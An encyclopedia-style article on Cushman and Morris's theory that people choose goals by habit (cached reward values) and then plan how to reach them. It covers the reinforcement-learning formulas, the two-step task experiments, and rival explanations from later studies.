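# Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris on how habit selects the goals that people plan for

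## Habit, planning and the problem of choosing a goal

Habitual goal selection is the hypothesis in cognitive psychology that people choose a goal by habit, based on how rewarding that goal has been in the past, and then plan how to reach it. Fiery Cushman, a professor of psychology at Harvard University, and Adam Morris, who later earned his doctorate there, proposed it in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015). They thought that many complex tasks require habit and planning at once, whereas most research at the time treated the two as competing for control of behaviour.

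### Habits, plans and the overfed rat

*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) introduces the distinction between habit and planning with the example of driving home from work. A driver who has taken the same road for years can follow it almost without thinking. But if someone at home asks for toilet paper, the driver has to keep a different goal in mind and find a way past the shop, which takes a mental map of the town and some effort.

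On most days a habitual driver and a planning driver turn at the same corners, so you can't tell them apart by watching. Psychologists separate habit from planning with the devaluation test. A rat learns that pressing a lever brings food pellets. The experimenter then takes it out of the box, lets it eat pellets until it wants no more, and puts it back. A rat that presses because it expects and wants a pellet should now stop. Some rats do, but others keep pressing. In Cushman (2013), *The Paradox of Automatic Planning*, a talk for the online forum Edge, the full rat presses the lever and leaves the food uneaten. Experimenters usually deliver no pellets during the test, so that the rat can't learn anything new about them.

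Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an action goal-directed if the animal acts on knowledge of what the action brings about and wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit requires neither condition. Behaviour tends to start out goal-directed and become habitual with long training. This shift also occurs in people. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues that Dolan and Dayan describe, people with little training responded to a drop in an outcome's value, while people with extensive training did not.

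### The two calculations

Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward, describes this contrast mathematically. The agent is in a state *s* (the situation it faces), takes an action *a*, arrives in a new state *s′* and collects a reward *r*. It needs to know *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*.

Model-free learning gets this number from experience. The agent learns how good an option is from the rewards that followed it, without representing what the option leads to. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, write it as a standard algorithm called Q-learning, which revises the estimate after every choice:

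$$Q_{MF}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{MF}(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \max_{a'} Q_{MF}(s',a') - Q_{MF}(s,a)\right)$$

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". *Q*<sub>MF</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the model-free estimate, *r* is the reward just received, and *a′* is any action available in the new state *s′*. The "max" term is the estimated value of the best of those actions. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The large brackets contain the difference between how the choice turned out and how the agent expected it to turn out. Suppose a lever press has an estimated value of 4, the learning rate is 0.1, and a press brings a reward of 10 with no further reward to follow. The new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (10 − 4), or 4.6. The agent stores this number, called a cached value, and looks it up the next time it has to choose.

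Model-based planning computes the number afresh from an internal model of the environment:

$$Q_{MB}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T'(s,a,s')\left(R'(s,a,s') + \max_{a'} Q_{MB}(s',a')\right)$$

*Q*<sub>MB</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the value the planner assigns to action *a* in state *s*. *T′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the agent's estimate of the probability that the action leads to state *s′*, and *R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is its estimate of the reward for that move. The primes mark these as the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. The sum runs over every state that might come next. If an action has a 40% chance of leading to a particular state, with a reward of 10 for getting there, that state adds 0.4 × (10 + the value of the best action from there) to the sum. *Q*<sub>MB</sub> appears on both sides of the equation, so to value one action the planner must also value the best action in each state that might follow, and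 so on until the task ends. Both equations give later rewards the same weight as early ones.

The two formulas give different values for the lever when the rat is overfed. Once the rat no longer wants pellets, *R′* for getting one falls to zero, and the planned value of the lever falls with it, before the rat has pressed the lever again. The cached value is still 4.6. One press without reward lowers it to 4.14, and it takes many more to bring it near zero.

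Morris and Cushman note that some researchers dispute whether model-free learning matches habit in the ordinary sense. If those critics are right, "habitual" is the wrong label for the mechanism in the 2015 paper, though the mechanism could still exist. The trade-off between model-free learning and planning is less controversial. An agent can look up a cached value quickly, but it needs a lot of experience before the value is useful. Planning makes better use of limited experience but takes longer at the moment of choice. Planning also competes with other mental work. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which people sometimes had to hold numbers in memory while choosing, and on those rounds their choices showed virtually no sign of planning.

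### A game that tells them apart

The devaluation test measures habit only once, after training. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, wanted to follow both kinds of control over hundreds of choices, so they designed what psychologists now call the two-step task. On each round, a player first chooses between two options labelled with Tibetan characters. That choice leads to one of two coloured screens, where the player chooses between two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so the player always has something to learn. Each first option leads to its own screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30% of the time, which is called a rare transition.

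Suppose the left option usually leads to the blue screen and the right option to the red screen. A player chooses left, lands on red by a rare transition, and wins money. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because a reward followed that choice. A planner becomes more likely to choose right, because the right option is more likely to lead to red. If the best choice on the red screen gains one unit of value, the planning equation adds 0.3 to the value of the left option and 0.7 to the value of the right.

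| Previous round | Model-free learner | Model-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | More likely to repeat first choice | More likely to repeat first choice |
| Common transition, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, win | More likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, no win | Less likely | More likely |

After common transitions the two make the same predictions, so the rare ones do all the work. (For the model-free side Daw and colleagues used a relative of the update above, in which the final reward also feeds straight back to the first choice. Plain one-step Q-learning would pass it back only on later rounds.)

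Seventeen people played 201 rounds each, and their choices showed a mixture of model-free learning and planning. A win made players more likely to repeat their first choice whatever the transition, as model-free learning predicts, but the size of the effect also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as planning predicts. The model-free effect was positive in 14 players and the planning effect in 10, and seven players showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that blends the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on planned ones. The group was small and the mixture varied between people, but later studies with the task have kept finding both effects.

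### Too many goals

A blend of this kind still treats the two systems as competing, with each separately evaluating the same button. The task also makes choosing a goal easier than it is outside the laboratory, where people aren't given a list of possible goals. As Kool and colleagues point out, the task contains only six states that anyone could plan towards: the two intermediate screens and the four end points.

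Full planning is impractical there because the number of possible plans grows too fast. With ten actions available at every step, there are already a million possible six-step plans. A goal makes planning easier because the planner can judge each candidate plan by how likely it is to reach the goal state, a situation that the person sets out to bring about, such as being at the dentist's at two o'clock with a bottle of ibuprofen. But the person still has to choose a goal. Kool and colleagues illustrate how impractical it would be to consider every candidate by imagining someone going through them in alphabetical order, from absconding with an aardvark to X-raying with a Xerox. Using planning to choose the goal is no better, because the person would have to run the planning calculation for every candidate to find out what it is worth, and having a goal was supposed to avoid that much computation.

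Cached values offer a way to choose a goal. A person can store a value for pursuing each goal in a given kind of situation and, when that situation recurs, choose a goal that has been rewarding before. The person then plans how to reach that one goal.

Cushman and Morris give the example of an experienced journalist who covers a different story every day. The journalist's goals hardly change: find out what happened that morning, consult the editor, obtain interviews, write a draft. Obtaining interviews is a good goal every day, so a cached value works well for selecting it. But the way to obtain them changes with the story. Whatever got the journalist in to see the president is little use for reaching a political dissident the next day, so repeating yesterday's phone calls out of habit would fail. A journalist who planned everything from scratch would lose time each morning deciding whether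 to seek interviews at all.

The example suits habitual goal selection, which works best when goals keep their value while the means of reaching them change daily. If a goal suddenly lost its value, the person should keep pursuing it anyway, with intelligent, up-to-date plans. In his doctoral dissertation, *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) mentions somebody who forms a habit of planning how to get her next cup of coffee. Such a habit could outlast a decision to give up caffeine.

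The argument gives a reason why a creature with limited time would do well to choose goals by cached value, at least in work like the journalist's, but it can't show that people do. Evolution and experience may not have led people to this solution, and there are others. In one, which Kool and colleagues describe and Keramati and colleagues tested, a person plans a few steps ahead and uses cached values to stand in for everything further off. That also makes planning manageable, and it requires no habit of choosing goals. To test whether people choose goals by cached value, Cushman and Morris altered the two-step task.

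### Ice cream and a promissory note

Cushman had presented much of this thinking in the Edge talk, two years before the paper, when he was an assistant professor at Brown University. He began by complaining that whenever he sat down to write a manuscript, he thought of Ben and Jerry's ice cream and was soon on his way out to get some. The thought comes automatically, and it takes effort to push it away and get back to the manuscript. But the trip itself is nothing like a reflex, because he has to find his shoes, leave the building and get to the shop. This makes the trip hard to place in a theory that sorts behaviour into automatic and controlled.

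Cushman's answer was that people select a goal automatically and then plan how to pursue it. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain involved in movement and in learning from reward, normally link a situation to an action that has paid off in it. He suggested that they can also link a state of mind to a mental step. His own basal ganglia, for example, had learned that good things follow when "get ice cream" enters working memory as a subgoal. Similarly, thinking about making a sandwich brings up the subgoal of getting bread. Otherwise the cook would face an endless list of possible next steps, including starting a manuscript and fetching his wife from the station. Cushman did not claim the idea as his own, and dated the basic insight to about a decade earlier.

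The psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked from the audience how this related to Newell and Simon's older idea that people solve problems by working backwards from where they want to be. Cushman replied that the search is just as large in that direction, since any number of things could come before a PhD. Kahneman objected that people with PhDs have a good deal in common, and that anyone can pick this up from the culture. Cushman agreed, but said that a person who has learned that three papers come before the doctorate still has to store that knowledge somewhere and have it come to mind at the right moment. He thought the basal ganglia were one plausible place.

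Cushman's own account also relied on culture, because trial and error seemed to him far too slow to teach a person all the links between goals and subgoals that a complicated life requires. For example, students don't learn that a doctorate requires a statistics class by failing to get the doctorate and trying again. He suggested that people learn many of these links from others, as children learn the steps of long division when teachers drill them. He also proposed that controlled thought could not start without cultural input, and that cultural knowledge would be of little use to a species unable to recombine it.

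This is a bolder idea than the one about the journalist, and it fits less easily with model-free learning, which changes a value only after a choice and its reward. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan raised a similar concern, saying that some of his automatic responses seemed to form after one explanation, without rehearsal. Cushman pointed to research on "fictive rewards", in which people see what they would have won by pulling a different lever. They learn from that information, apparently through the same brain mechanisms they use to learn from real winnings. Cushman said this was not a complete answer.

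He told the audience of the cultural idea, "That's a promissory note, we haven't done the research yet." He had earlier used the same phrase for the wider field, in which he thought people were only starting to frame the questions properly. He said the suggestion that working memory and the basal ganglia together solve the problem of planning through subgoals "may go flop," but he thought it had "a lot of promise."

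## The 2015 model and its experiments

The model in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* is hierarchical: a choice of goal comes first and governs the choice of actions. One round goes like this:

1. The person is in a familiar kind of situation and looks up the cached value of each goal she might pursue there.
2. She selects a goal, usually one with a high value.
3. She uses her internal model of the environment to work out which actions are likely to reach that goal state, and takes them.
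4. She receives a reward, or fails to.
5. She adjusts the cached value of the goal to take account of what she received.

The last step is the Q-learning update with a goal in place of an action. For a task in which the reward comes at the end of the round, a simplified version is:

$$G(s,g) \leftarrow G(s,g) + \alpha\,(r - G(s,g))$$

Here *G*(*s*, *g*) is the cached value of pursuing goal *g* in situation *s*. As before, α is the learning rate and *r* is the reward. A goal's value depends on the situation, so "obtain interviews" can be worth a lot in the newsroom and nothing at a family dinner.

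After a person chooses a goal, this rule raises the goal's value if something good follows and lowers it if something bad follows, whether or not she reached the goal. This is in a sense a flaw, but it also gave Cushman and Morris a way to test the model.

### Costs and benefits

Cushman and Morris expressed the mechanism as a reinforcement-learning model and used it to illustrate the mechanism's advantages and disadvantages. One advantage is that it requires less computation. To use made-up numbers, suppose a person has 20 possible goals and 100 plans worth checking for each. Choosing the goal by planning means evaluating 2,000 plans. Choosing it by cached value means looking up 20 numbers and then evaluating 100 plans. With 200 possible goals, planning means evaluating 20,000 plans, while using cached values means looking up 200 numbers and still evaluating only 100 plans.

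Storing values for goals also reduces how much a person has to learn. A purely model-free learner has to try an action to learn its value, so if ten actions lead to the same place, it has ten values to learn. Someone who stores a value for the goal has only one to learn, and she can use an eleventh action as soon as it becomes available, provided she knows where it leads.

The drawback is that the goal's value can be wrong. It may be out of date, as with the coffee drinker who has decided to give up caffeine, or it may reflect luck. If the journalist fails to get an interview but overhears a better story in the lift on his way out, the update still raises the value of seeking interviews. A planner would attribute the success to being in the lift, and would see no more reason than before to seek interviews tomorrow.

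A less rigid arrangement might limit this damage. Kool and colleagues suggest that cached values could set how likely each possible action is to reach the planning stage, where the person would compare several actions properly. The person would consider an option with an inflated value too often, but could still reject it during planning.

Kool and colleagues also predicted that people would rely less on habitual goal selection when the stakes were higher. They describe an experiment in which some rounds of a two-step task paid five times as much as others. Players planned more on the higher-paying rounds, but only in a version of the task where planning earned more money. Kool and colleagues took this to mean that people weigh the benefit of planning against its effort. They left open whether people who find planning especially effortful rely more on habitual goal selection.

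### Red, blue and green

The original two-step task can't test the model, because each coloured screen has only one first option that usually leads to it. Suppose a player chooses left, wins, and becomes more likely to choose left again. The win may have raised the value of pressing left or the value of trying to reach the blue screen. Since pressing left is the best way to reach the blue screen, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

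Cushman and Morris ran several modified versions of the task, one of which Kool and colleagues describe. On each round, the player sees two actions drawn from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one. Every action also has the same low probability of leading to a green state. The rewards in the 2015 study varied in size, whereas players in Daw and colleagues' task either received a reward or didn't.

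A player who picks action 1 over action 2 is presumably trying to get to blue, and on most rounds she does. On a critical trial she lands on green, which no action is especially likely to lead to, and collects whatever reward is there. The key measure is how this reward affects her later choice between action 3 and an action that usually leads to red.

To a planner the reward makes no difference. Suppose the chance of green is 20%, the figure that Morris and Cushman used in a related task in 2019, and write *V* for the value of being in a state. The planned values of actions 3 and 2 are then:

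$$Q_{MB}(3) = 0.8\,V(\text{blue}) + 0.2\,V(\text{green})$$

$$Q_{MB}(2) = 0.8\,V(\text{red}) + 0.2\,V(\text{green})$$

Subtracting one action's value from the other's cancels the green term, leaving 0.8 × (*V*(blue) − *V*(red)). A win on green raises the value of both actions equally, so it gives the planner no reason to prefer either. In the original task, the researchers had to separate the opposing influences of planning and model-free learning on the same choice. They don't have to do that here, because a win on green doesn't affect the choice through planning.

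A model-free learner that stores values only for actions responds to the win by raising the value of action 1. But it learns nothing about action 3, which it didn't take. So if the win makes players more likely to choose action 3, neither planning nor a cached value for action 1 can explain it. Some of the credit must have gone to what actions 1 and 3 share in this task, which is that they usually lead to blue.

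The argument assumes that players believe every action is equally likely to lead to green. A player who wrongly thought action 1 was especially likely to lead there would have a sensible reason to choose it again after winning at green. She would still have no reason to choose action 3, unless she held the same false belief about both of the actions that usually lead to blue. In their 2019 task, Morris and Cushman told players that the rare transition was completely random, and asked them at the end whether they had believed that the two first choices were equally likely to produce it.

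### A worked example

Turning values into predictions about behaviour requires a rule for choosing. Morris and Cushman use the softmax rule, a formula that makes better options more likely without making them certain. Leaving out an extra term for the tendency to repeat the previous action, it is:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

*P*(*a*) is the probability of choosing action *a*, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions on offer. The number β sets how sensitive the player is to differences in value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the better option. (The tendency to repeat an action matters in the original task, where it can look like learning. It can't help action 3 here, because the player has just pressed something else.)

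The numbers in this example don't come from the experiments. Every value starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.2 and β = 1. The player chooses action 1, lands on green and receives a reward of 5. Assume the reward counts in full towards her first choice.

If she credits the goal of reaching blue, its value rises to 0 + 0.2 × (5 − 0) = 1. On the next round she has to choose between action 3, which serves a goal worth 1, and action 2, which serves a goal worth 0. She picks action 3 with probability *e*¹ / (*e*¹ + *e*⁰), or about 0.73.

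If she credits only action 1, that action is now worth 1 and the other three are still worth 0, so she is equally likely to choose 3 or 2. If she plans instead, she raises the value of green to 1. Each action has a 20% chance of leading to green, so all four gain 0.2 and she is again equally likely to choose 3 or 2.

| Choice on the next round | Credits the goal "blue" | Credits action 1 only | Plans |
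|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 or action 2 | 0.73 choose action 1 | 0.73 choose action 1 | 0.50 |
| Action 3 or action 2 | 0.73 choose action 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Offering only action 1 again could have revealed model-free learning, but the experimenters needed the rounds with action 3 to determine what that learning was attached to.

Likewise, if the player loses 5 points on green, the value of aiming for blue falls to −1 and she picks action 3 with a probability of only about 0.27. If the rewards vary in size, a researcher can check whether the player is more likely to choose action 3 the more points she received on green.

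Real players should show a weaker pattern, because they also plan. Cushman and Morris, like Daw and colleagues before them, assumed that choices reflect a weighted mixture of the two kinds of value, which Morris and Cushman write as:

$$Q_{combined}(s,a) = \omega\, Q_{MB}(s,a) + (1-\omega)\, Q_{MF}(s,a)$$

The weight ω runs from 0, for a player who never plans, to 1, for a player who only plans. When the goal-based values from the example are used as the model-free term and ω is 0.5, the advantage of action 3 shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the probability of choosing it falls from 0.73 to 0.62.

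The same arithmetic shows how misplaced credit can lead the player to favour the worse colour. Suppose that red is the better colour, and that she has learned a value of 0.5 for aiming at red and 0 for aiming at blue. Using goal values alone, she picks a red-directed action 62% of the time. She then chooses action 1, lands on green and wins 5 points, which raises her learned value for aiming at blue to 1. She now picks blue 62% of the time. Her preference has reversed, although she has learned nothing about how many points the red or blue state gives.

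### What the players did

The players behaved as the model predicts. Kool and colleagues report that, "across several experiments", rewards that players received on green after an action aimed at one colour influenced their later choice of a different action aimed at that colour. Cushman co-wrote both this account and the 2015 paper. But Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, who had no part in the original work, summarise it similarly in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (2024), as showing that past reward influences which goal states people select.

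This result is evidence against two simple accounts of the player. A pure planner would have ignored the reward on green, and a player who stored values only for individual actions would not have used that reward when choosing action 3. The result is still compatible with players doing a good deal of both planning and storing action values. Kool and colleagues give the direction of the effect but not its size, so we can't tell how much of a person's behaviour the mechanism controls. A small carry-over from action 1 to action 3 would be enough to show that some credit goes to goals, even if planning decided most of the choices.

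The players also needed some knowledge of where the actions led. Someone who had learned only that action 1 was good, and not that actions 1 and 3 both tend to lead to blue, could not have transferred the credit to action 3 on that basis. So the effect that reveals a cached value also depends on an internal model. Cushman and Morris had this cooperation between habit and planning in mind, although the planning is very simple, since the player only has to know which of two buttons usually leads to blue.

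*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* describes the use of the mechanism as "spontaneous". The word seems fair, since the task gives players no incentive to use the mechanism. Green rewards carry no information about whether to aim for red or blue, so a player who let them affect her choice would earn no more. She could also easily compare the two colours by planning, so the usual reason for choosing goals by cached value, that there are too many to evaluate, doesn't apply.

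If people use cached values to choose between two goals when they have no need to, they may well do so when they have thousands of goals, too many to choose between by planning. This gives the theory some support, because a mechanism that appears even when it is useless is unlikely to be a special strategy for this game. But a choice between red and blue is weak evidence of how cached values would cope with thousands of goals, because cached values need experience. Participants got plenty of it with two goals, whereas a person will have pursued many of those thousands once or never.

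### From a coloured state to a habit

The critical trials measure how a reward changes a later choice of goal. Calling this effect a habit assumes a link between model-free learning and habit, which is disputed. In ordinary speech, a habit is something a person has done many times and finds hard to stop. A single lucky round can produce the effect, as in the worked example, so it might be how such a habit begins, but it isn't yet a habit.

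Ballard and colleagues make three predictions about a real goal habit. People should carry out the habitual goal better than other goals, find it harder to adapt when the situation calls for a different goal, and keep selecting the habitual goal after the conditions that created the habit have changed. The preference for action 3 after a win on green doesn't establish any of these. A player could show this preference strongly and still stop choosing blue as soon as it stopped producing rewards.

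In the critical trials, a reward does keep affecting a choice to which it is irrelevant, which is a kind of irrationality that habits also have. Morris makes this central to his dissertation, where he reports that people keep setting a goal after being rewarded for it, even when they know the reward has no bearing on the present situation. This is closer to the coffee drinker's predicament than a mere preference for blue would be.

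The coffee drinker also came up with her goal herself. In the experiments, the goals were built into the game and were all colours, so a player had only to remember that two buttons usually led to blue. Many important everyday goals are vaguer and take longer to reach. Ballard and colleagues give the example of someone with a habit of exercising, who might go to a gym one day and read about exercise the next. She has to recognise these very different activities as ways to pursue that goal, and often has to think of them herself.

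## Rival explanations and later experiments

*Habitual control of goal selection in humans* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2015, in the same issue as a two-page commentary, *Of goals and habits*. Other researchers were also looking for ways habit and planning could work together, but they disagreed about what role each should play. Some doubted that games like the two-step task measure habit at all.

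### What sits on top

Hierarchical reinforcement learning arranged choices in layers before Cushman and Morris did. Its agents can choose a whole routine as well as a single action. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, give the example of deciding to log in to an email account, which takes a string of key presses and mouse clicks. In the version they describe, such a routine is called an "option". It has a rule for when it can start, a policy for what to do in each state, a rule for when it ends, and a "pseudo-reward" for certain outcomes, which in effect makes those outcomes its goals.

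A model-free agent stores a value for each option and learns by trial and error how to carry it out. A model-based agent tries options out in its internal model. If its model also includes where each option is likely to end, the agent can skip simulating the steps in between. Botvinick and Weinstein simulated an agent finding the shortest path through a set of connected rooms. The agent needed far less planning when it had options for reaching the doorways, and even less when it could jump straight to a doorway in its model.

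The 2015 mechanism combines the two kinds of agent by choosing a goal model-free and then planning how to reach it. Earlier research had laid some of the groundwork. Brain-imaging studies cited by Botvinick and Weinstein had found signs that the brain compares outcomes with expectations for subgoals as well as for final goals. Morris and Cushman also mention that O'Reilly and Frank used model-free learning to explain how the brain controls what enters working memory. Cushman's account of "get ice cream" entering working memory as a subgoal relies on much the same idea.

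Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that people choose a goal by planning and then use habits to reach it. In their example, a person decides by planning to eat at a restaurant across the road. This triggers a habitual action sequence in which she walks to the crossing point, looks left and crosses, without a fresh decision at each step. She returns to planning when she has to choose from the menu. On Cushman and Morris's account, she would choose the restaurant by habit and plan how to get there. Both accounts could be right about the same trip if she picks the restaurant by its cached value, plans a route and crosses each road by habit.

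A third arrangement is the one in which a person plans a few steps ahead and uses cached values for everything further off. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call it "plan-until-habit". For one step of planning, and leaving out their discount for later rewards, the value of an action is:

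$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T'(s,a,s')\left(R'(s,a,s') + \max_{a'} Q_{MF}(s',a')\right)$$

This is the planning equation with a cached value in place of the last term. To test it, they gave 30 students a game with two successive choices and four possible end points, only one of which held a reward at any time. The reward stayed put for about five rounds and then moved. Each choice led to its usual next state 70% of the time. After a win, the three strategies recommend different first choices on the next round:

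| Transitions on the winning round | Full planning | One step, then cached values | Pure habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Half the players had two seconds for each response and half had 0.7 seconds. Both groups mixed full planning with one-step planning, and the hurried group did less full planning. The best-fitting models for both groups included no pure habit in the first choice.

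Keramati and colleagues say that the 2015 mechanism can't explain these results. A player who wins and then aims for the same state will make the same first choice again, whatever the transitions were, so she should look like someone acting from pure habit. This is a problem for Cushman and Morris, because it suggests that people don't choose goals by cached value in every game that allows it. But plan-until-habit can't explain the 2015 result, because after a win on green, a player who looks one step ahead has no more reason to prefer action 3 than a full planner does. The games may also encourage different strategies. In the three-stage game, a player who has just found the reward has a good idea of where it will be next, which makes planning worthwhile.

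### One system, used repeatedly

O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, doubt that the brain has two separate systems that could be arranged one above the other. In their computer model, a "Proposer" in the cortex suggests a plan, a "Predictor" works out where the plan would lead, and an "Actor" in the basal ganglia accepts or rejects it. If the Actor rejects the plan, the cycle repeats with another. They think that most habitual behaviour occurs when the Actor quickly approves the first suggestion. Deliberation uses the same circuits for more rounds. They see their framework as similar to Cushman and Morris's, except that in their own the same circuits do these jobs one after another.

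They trained a network of this kind by giving it one of ten situations and one of four goals on each trial. The Proposer began by suggesting plans more or less at random, and gradually needed fewer attempts. The simulation therefore shows how practice could bring a good plan to mind once a goal is given, whereas Cushman and Morris wanted to explain how people choose the goal.

Experiments on rats offer some support for separating the suggestion of an action from its approval. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) describes one in which rats learned two actions that always alternated, each with its own food. The experimenters then stopped the food until the rats gave up, and delivered the first food for free. The rats chose the second action, which normally came next, even when the experimenters had made the first food less desirable. When the experimenters instead reduced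 the value of the food that an action earned, the rats still selected the action but performed it less vigorously. It seems that a learned cue brings the action to mind, and that the value of its outcome then affects how readily the rat carries it out.

### Sequences that look like model-free learning

Dezfouli and Balleine also used their hierarchy to reinterpret the original two-step task. Suppose a player decides in advance to press left and then right, whichever screen comes up in between, and wins. If she treats the two presses as a single option, she learns that "left, then right" led to a win and chooses it again, even if the win came through a rare transition, because she wasn't responding to the screen in between. Researchers usually take repeating the first choice after such a win as a sign of model-free learning, but she chose the sequence by planning.

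Fifteen people played 270 rounds of a version that used the same two keys on every screen. If players were repeating whole sequences, those who won and repeated their first press should also have tended to repeat the second, even on a different screen. They did, and they made the second press faster when they repeated it. Models with planned sequences also fitted the choices better than models that mixed planning with cached values for single actions. Dezfouli and Balleine concluded that model-free learning wasn't needed to explain the habits in their data, although it might still operate alongside sequences.

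Morris and Cushman replied that planned sequences can imitate model-free learning only if all wins look alike to the player. In the original task, every win ends with the same picture of money, so a player who carries out a sequence automatically can finish it knowing that she won but not which screen she passed through. Morris and Cushman therefore used payoffs from −5 to 5 points, which drifted separately for each of the four second-stage options. A player who still thought only in terms of payoffs would have to keep track of eleven possible results and 44 probabilities. It is much easier to remember the four options and what each one pays. But a planner who knows which option paid will choose the sequence most likely to lead back to it, which after a rare transition means changing her first choice.

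They first checked this reasoning on simulated players, and the sequence planners stopped looking model-free. They then analysed the choices of 96 people who played 125 rounds each. Higher payoffs still made people more likely to repeat their first choice regardless of the transition, with a regression coefficient of 0.16. The coefficient for the planning effect was 0.29. The average weight on planning was 0.44, and only 16% of players had a weight above 0.9. The players also showed Dezfouli and Balleine's signs of action sequences, in both their choices and their reaction times, so they seemed to be using both mechanisms. (When Morris and Cushman fitted models to individual choices, the evidence for sequences was weaker, with probabilities of 0.60 for the leading model, which included them, and 0.40 for one that didn't.)

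The argument still had a gap, because a player might also go through the final screen automatically and credit the payoff to the sequence without noticing where she had ended up. In their second experiment, Morris and Cushman had both first choices lead to the same red screen 20% of the time. As with green in the 2015 task, a planner should ignore what she wins there, but a player who caches values for sequences should repeat the whole sequence after a good payoff on red.

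The 197 people Morris and Cushman analysed did neither. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a better payoff on red, and each extra point raised the odds by about 22% (a coefficient of 0.20). But they showed the sign of a repeated sequence only after common transitions. Morris and Cushman concluded that people had chosen sequences by planning, as Dezfouli and Balleine supposed, and single actions partly by cached value.

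The second experiment doesn't show whether players cached a value for an action or for a goal. Each first choice usually led to its own screen, so players who repeated a choice may have been pursuing the same goal again. The 2015 task does separate the two, and the action-sequence objection has little force against it. Its rewards were already graded, and a player who had credited the reward to a sequence beginning with action 1 would have no reason to choose action 3 afterwards, because that sequence doesn't contain action 3.

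### Players with the wrong idea

Feher da Silva and Hare argue more generally that a player can look model-free because she plans from a mistaken picture of the game. In Morris and Cushman's example, a player thinks that a rare transition from the left option leads somewhere different from where the right option usually leads. If she wins after that transition, she'll choose left again, which is the right choice given what she believes. In the extreme case, a player may believe that repeating whatever was last rewarded earns more money.

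Cushman and Morris reply that planning with a mistaken model is still planning, and there is no obvious reason why it should take less effort. Mistaken planning therefore makes it hard to explain why people look more model-free when they have other things to hold in mind. Cushman and Morris also cite brain recordings as evidence for model-free learning. But they call the question "an active area of debate" and don't claim to have ruled out every mistaken model.

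The objection can also apply to the 2015 task, but only if the player makes a more specific mistake. The player might think there are two green states, one for people aiming at blue and another for people aiming at red. A win after action 1 would then suggest that action 3 is good too, and planning alone would produce the carry-over. Such a mistake is plausible. Morris and Cushman warned players that rare transitions were random, but in their second experiment they still had to exclude 84 of the remaining 281 people, who said they hadn't believed that both first choices were equally likely to lead to red, or that both actions on the red screen paid the same. The exclusions should have removed many of the mistaken players, but they depend on people reporting their beliefs accurately.

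Balleine and Dezfouli object more broadly to games of this type. In the experiments that first distinguished habits from goal-directed actions, animals explored at their own pace and discovered for themselves what their actions did. Players of a two-step task learn much of its structure from instructions, and it can be hard to tell what they have understood. Balleine and Dezfouli also warn against calling an action a habit just because it fails a test for planning, since confusion or forgetfulness could also cause a failure. The carry-over in the 2015 task is better evidence than a failed test, because Cushman and Morris predicted a particular change in choice and found it. But if confusion can produce the same change, the result doesn't establish a cached value.

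### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig raised a different problem in *Habits without values* (2019). As O'Reilly and colleagues summarise the argument, it is odd to explain habits by learned values when habits are best known for persisting after a reward has lost its value. The two kinds of reinforcement learning are also hard to separate in the brain. Miller and colleagues assign both kinds to the goal-directed system and attribute habits to a separate process that strengthens a response each time a person repeats it, whether or not it is rewarded.

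O'Reilly and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but don't accept that habits don't involve value. They think even someone acting from habit has decided, usually without noticing, that more careful thought isn't worth the effort. They would expect her to stop if the habit were obviously about to cause serious harm.

A habit built purely by repetition can't explain the 2015 result. If repetition alone built the habit, a player who chose action 1 would become a little more inclined to aim for blue whether she gained or lost five points on green. In the experiments, however, the reward on green affected her later choice. But on Miller and colleagues' account, a goal habit could still develop later, once reward had led someone to pursue the same goal many times.

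### When the rewards stop

Ballard and colleagues tested whether reward can create a lasting goal habit. They showed 86 people a cloud of moving shapes, with a symbol in the middle that indicated whether to judge its colour, its shape or its direction of motion. For each person, one of these rules earned a reward on 85% of correct answers and the other two on 15%. After six blocks of 96 trials and a six-minute break, participants did two more blocks, knowing that they could no longer earn anything.

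Participants remained better at the rule that had earned high rewards. In the final blocks, the odds of a correct answer were 1.15 times as high for that rule as for the others, compared with 1.19 times while rewards were available. Someone who gets 74% of answers right on the other rules would therefore get about 77% right on that one. Responses under that rule were also 1.7% faster. Ballard and colleagues fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. The results indicated that participants gathered evidence more efficiently under the formerly rewarded rule, and that in the final blocks they also started gathering it sooner.

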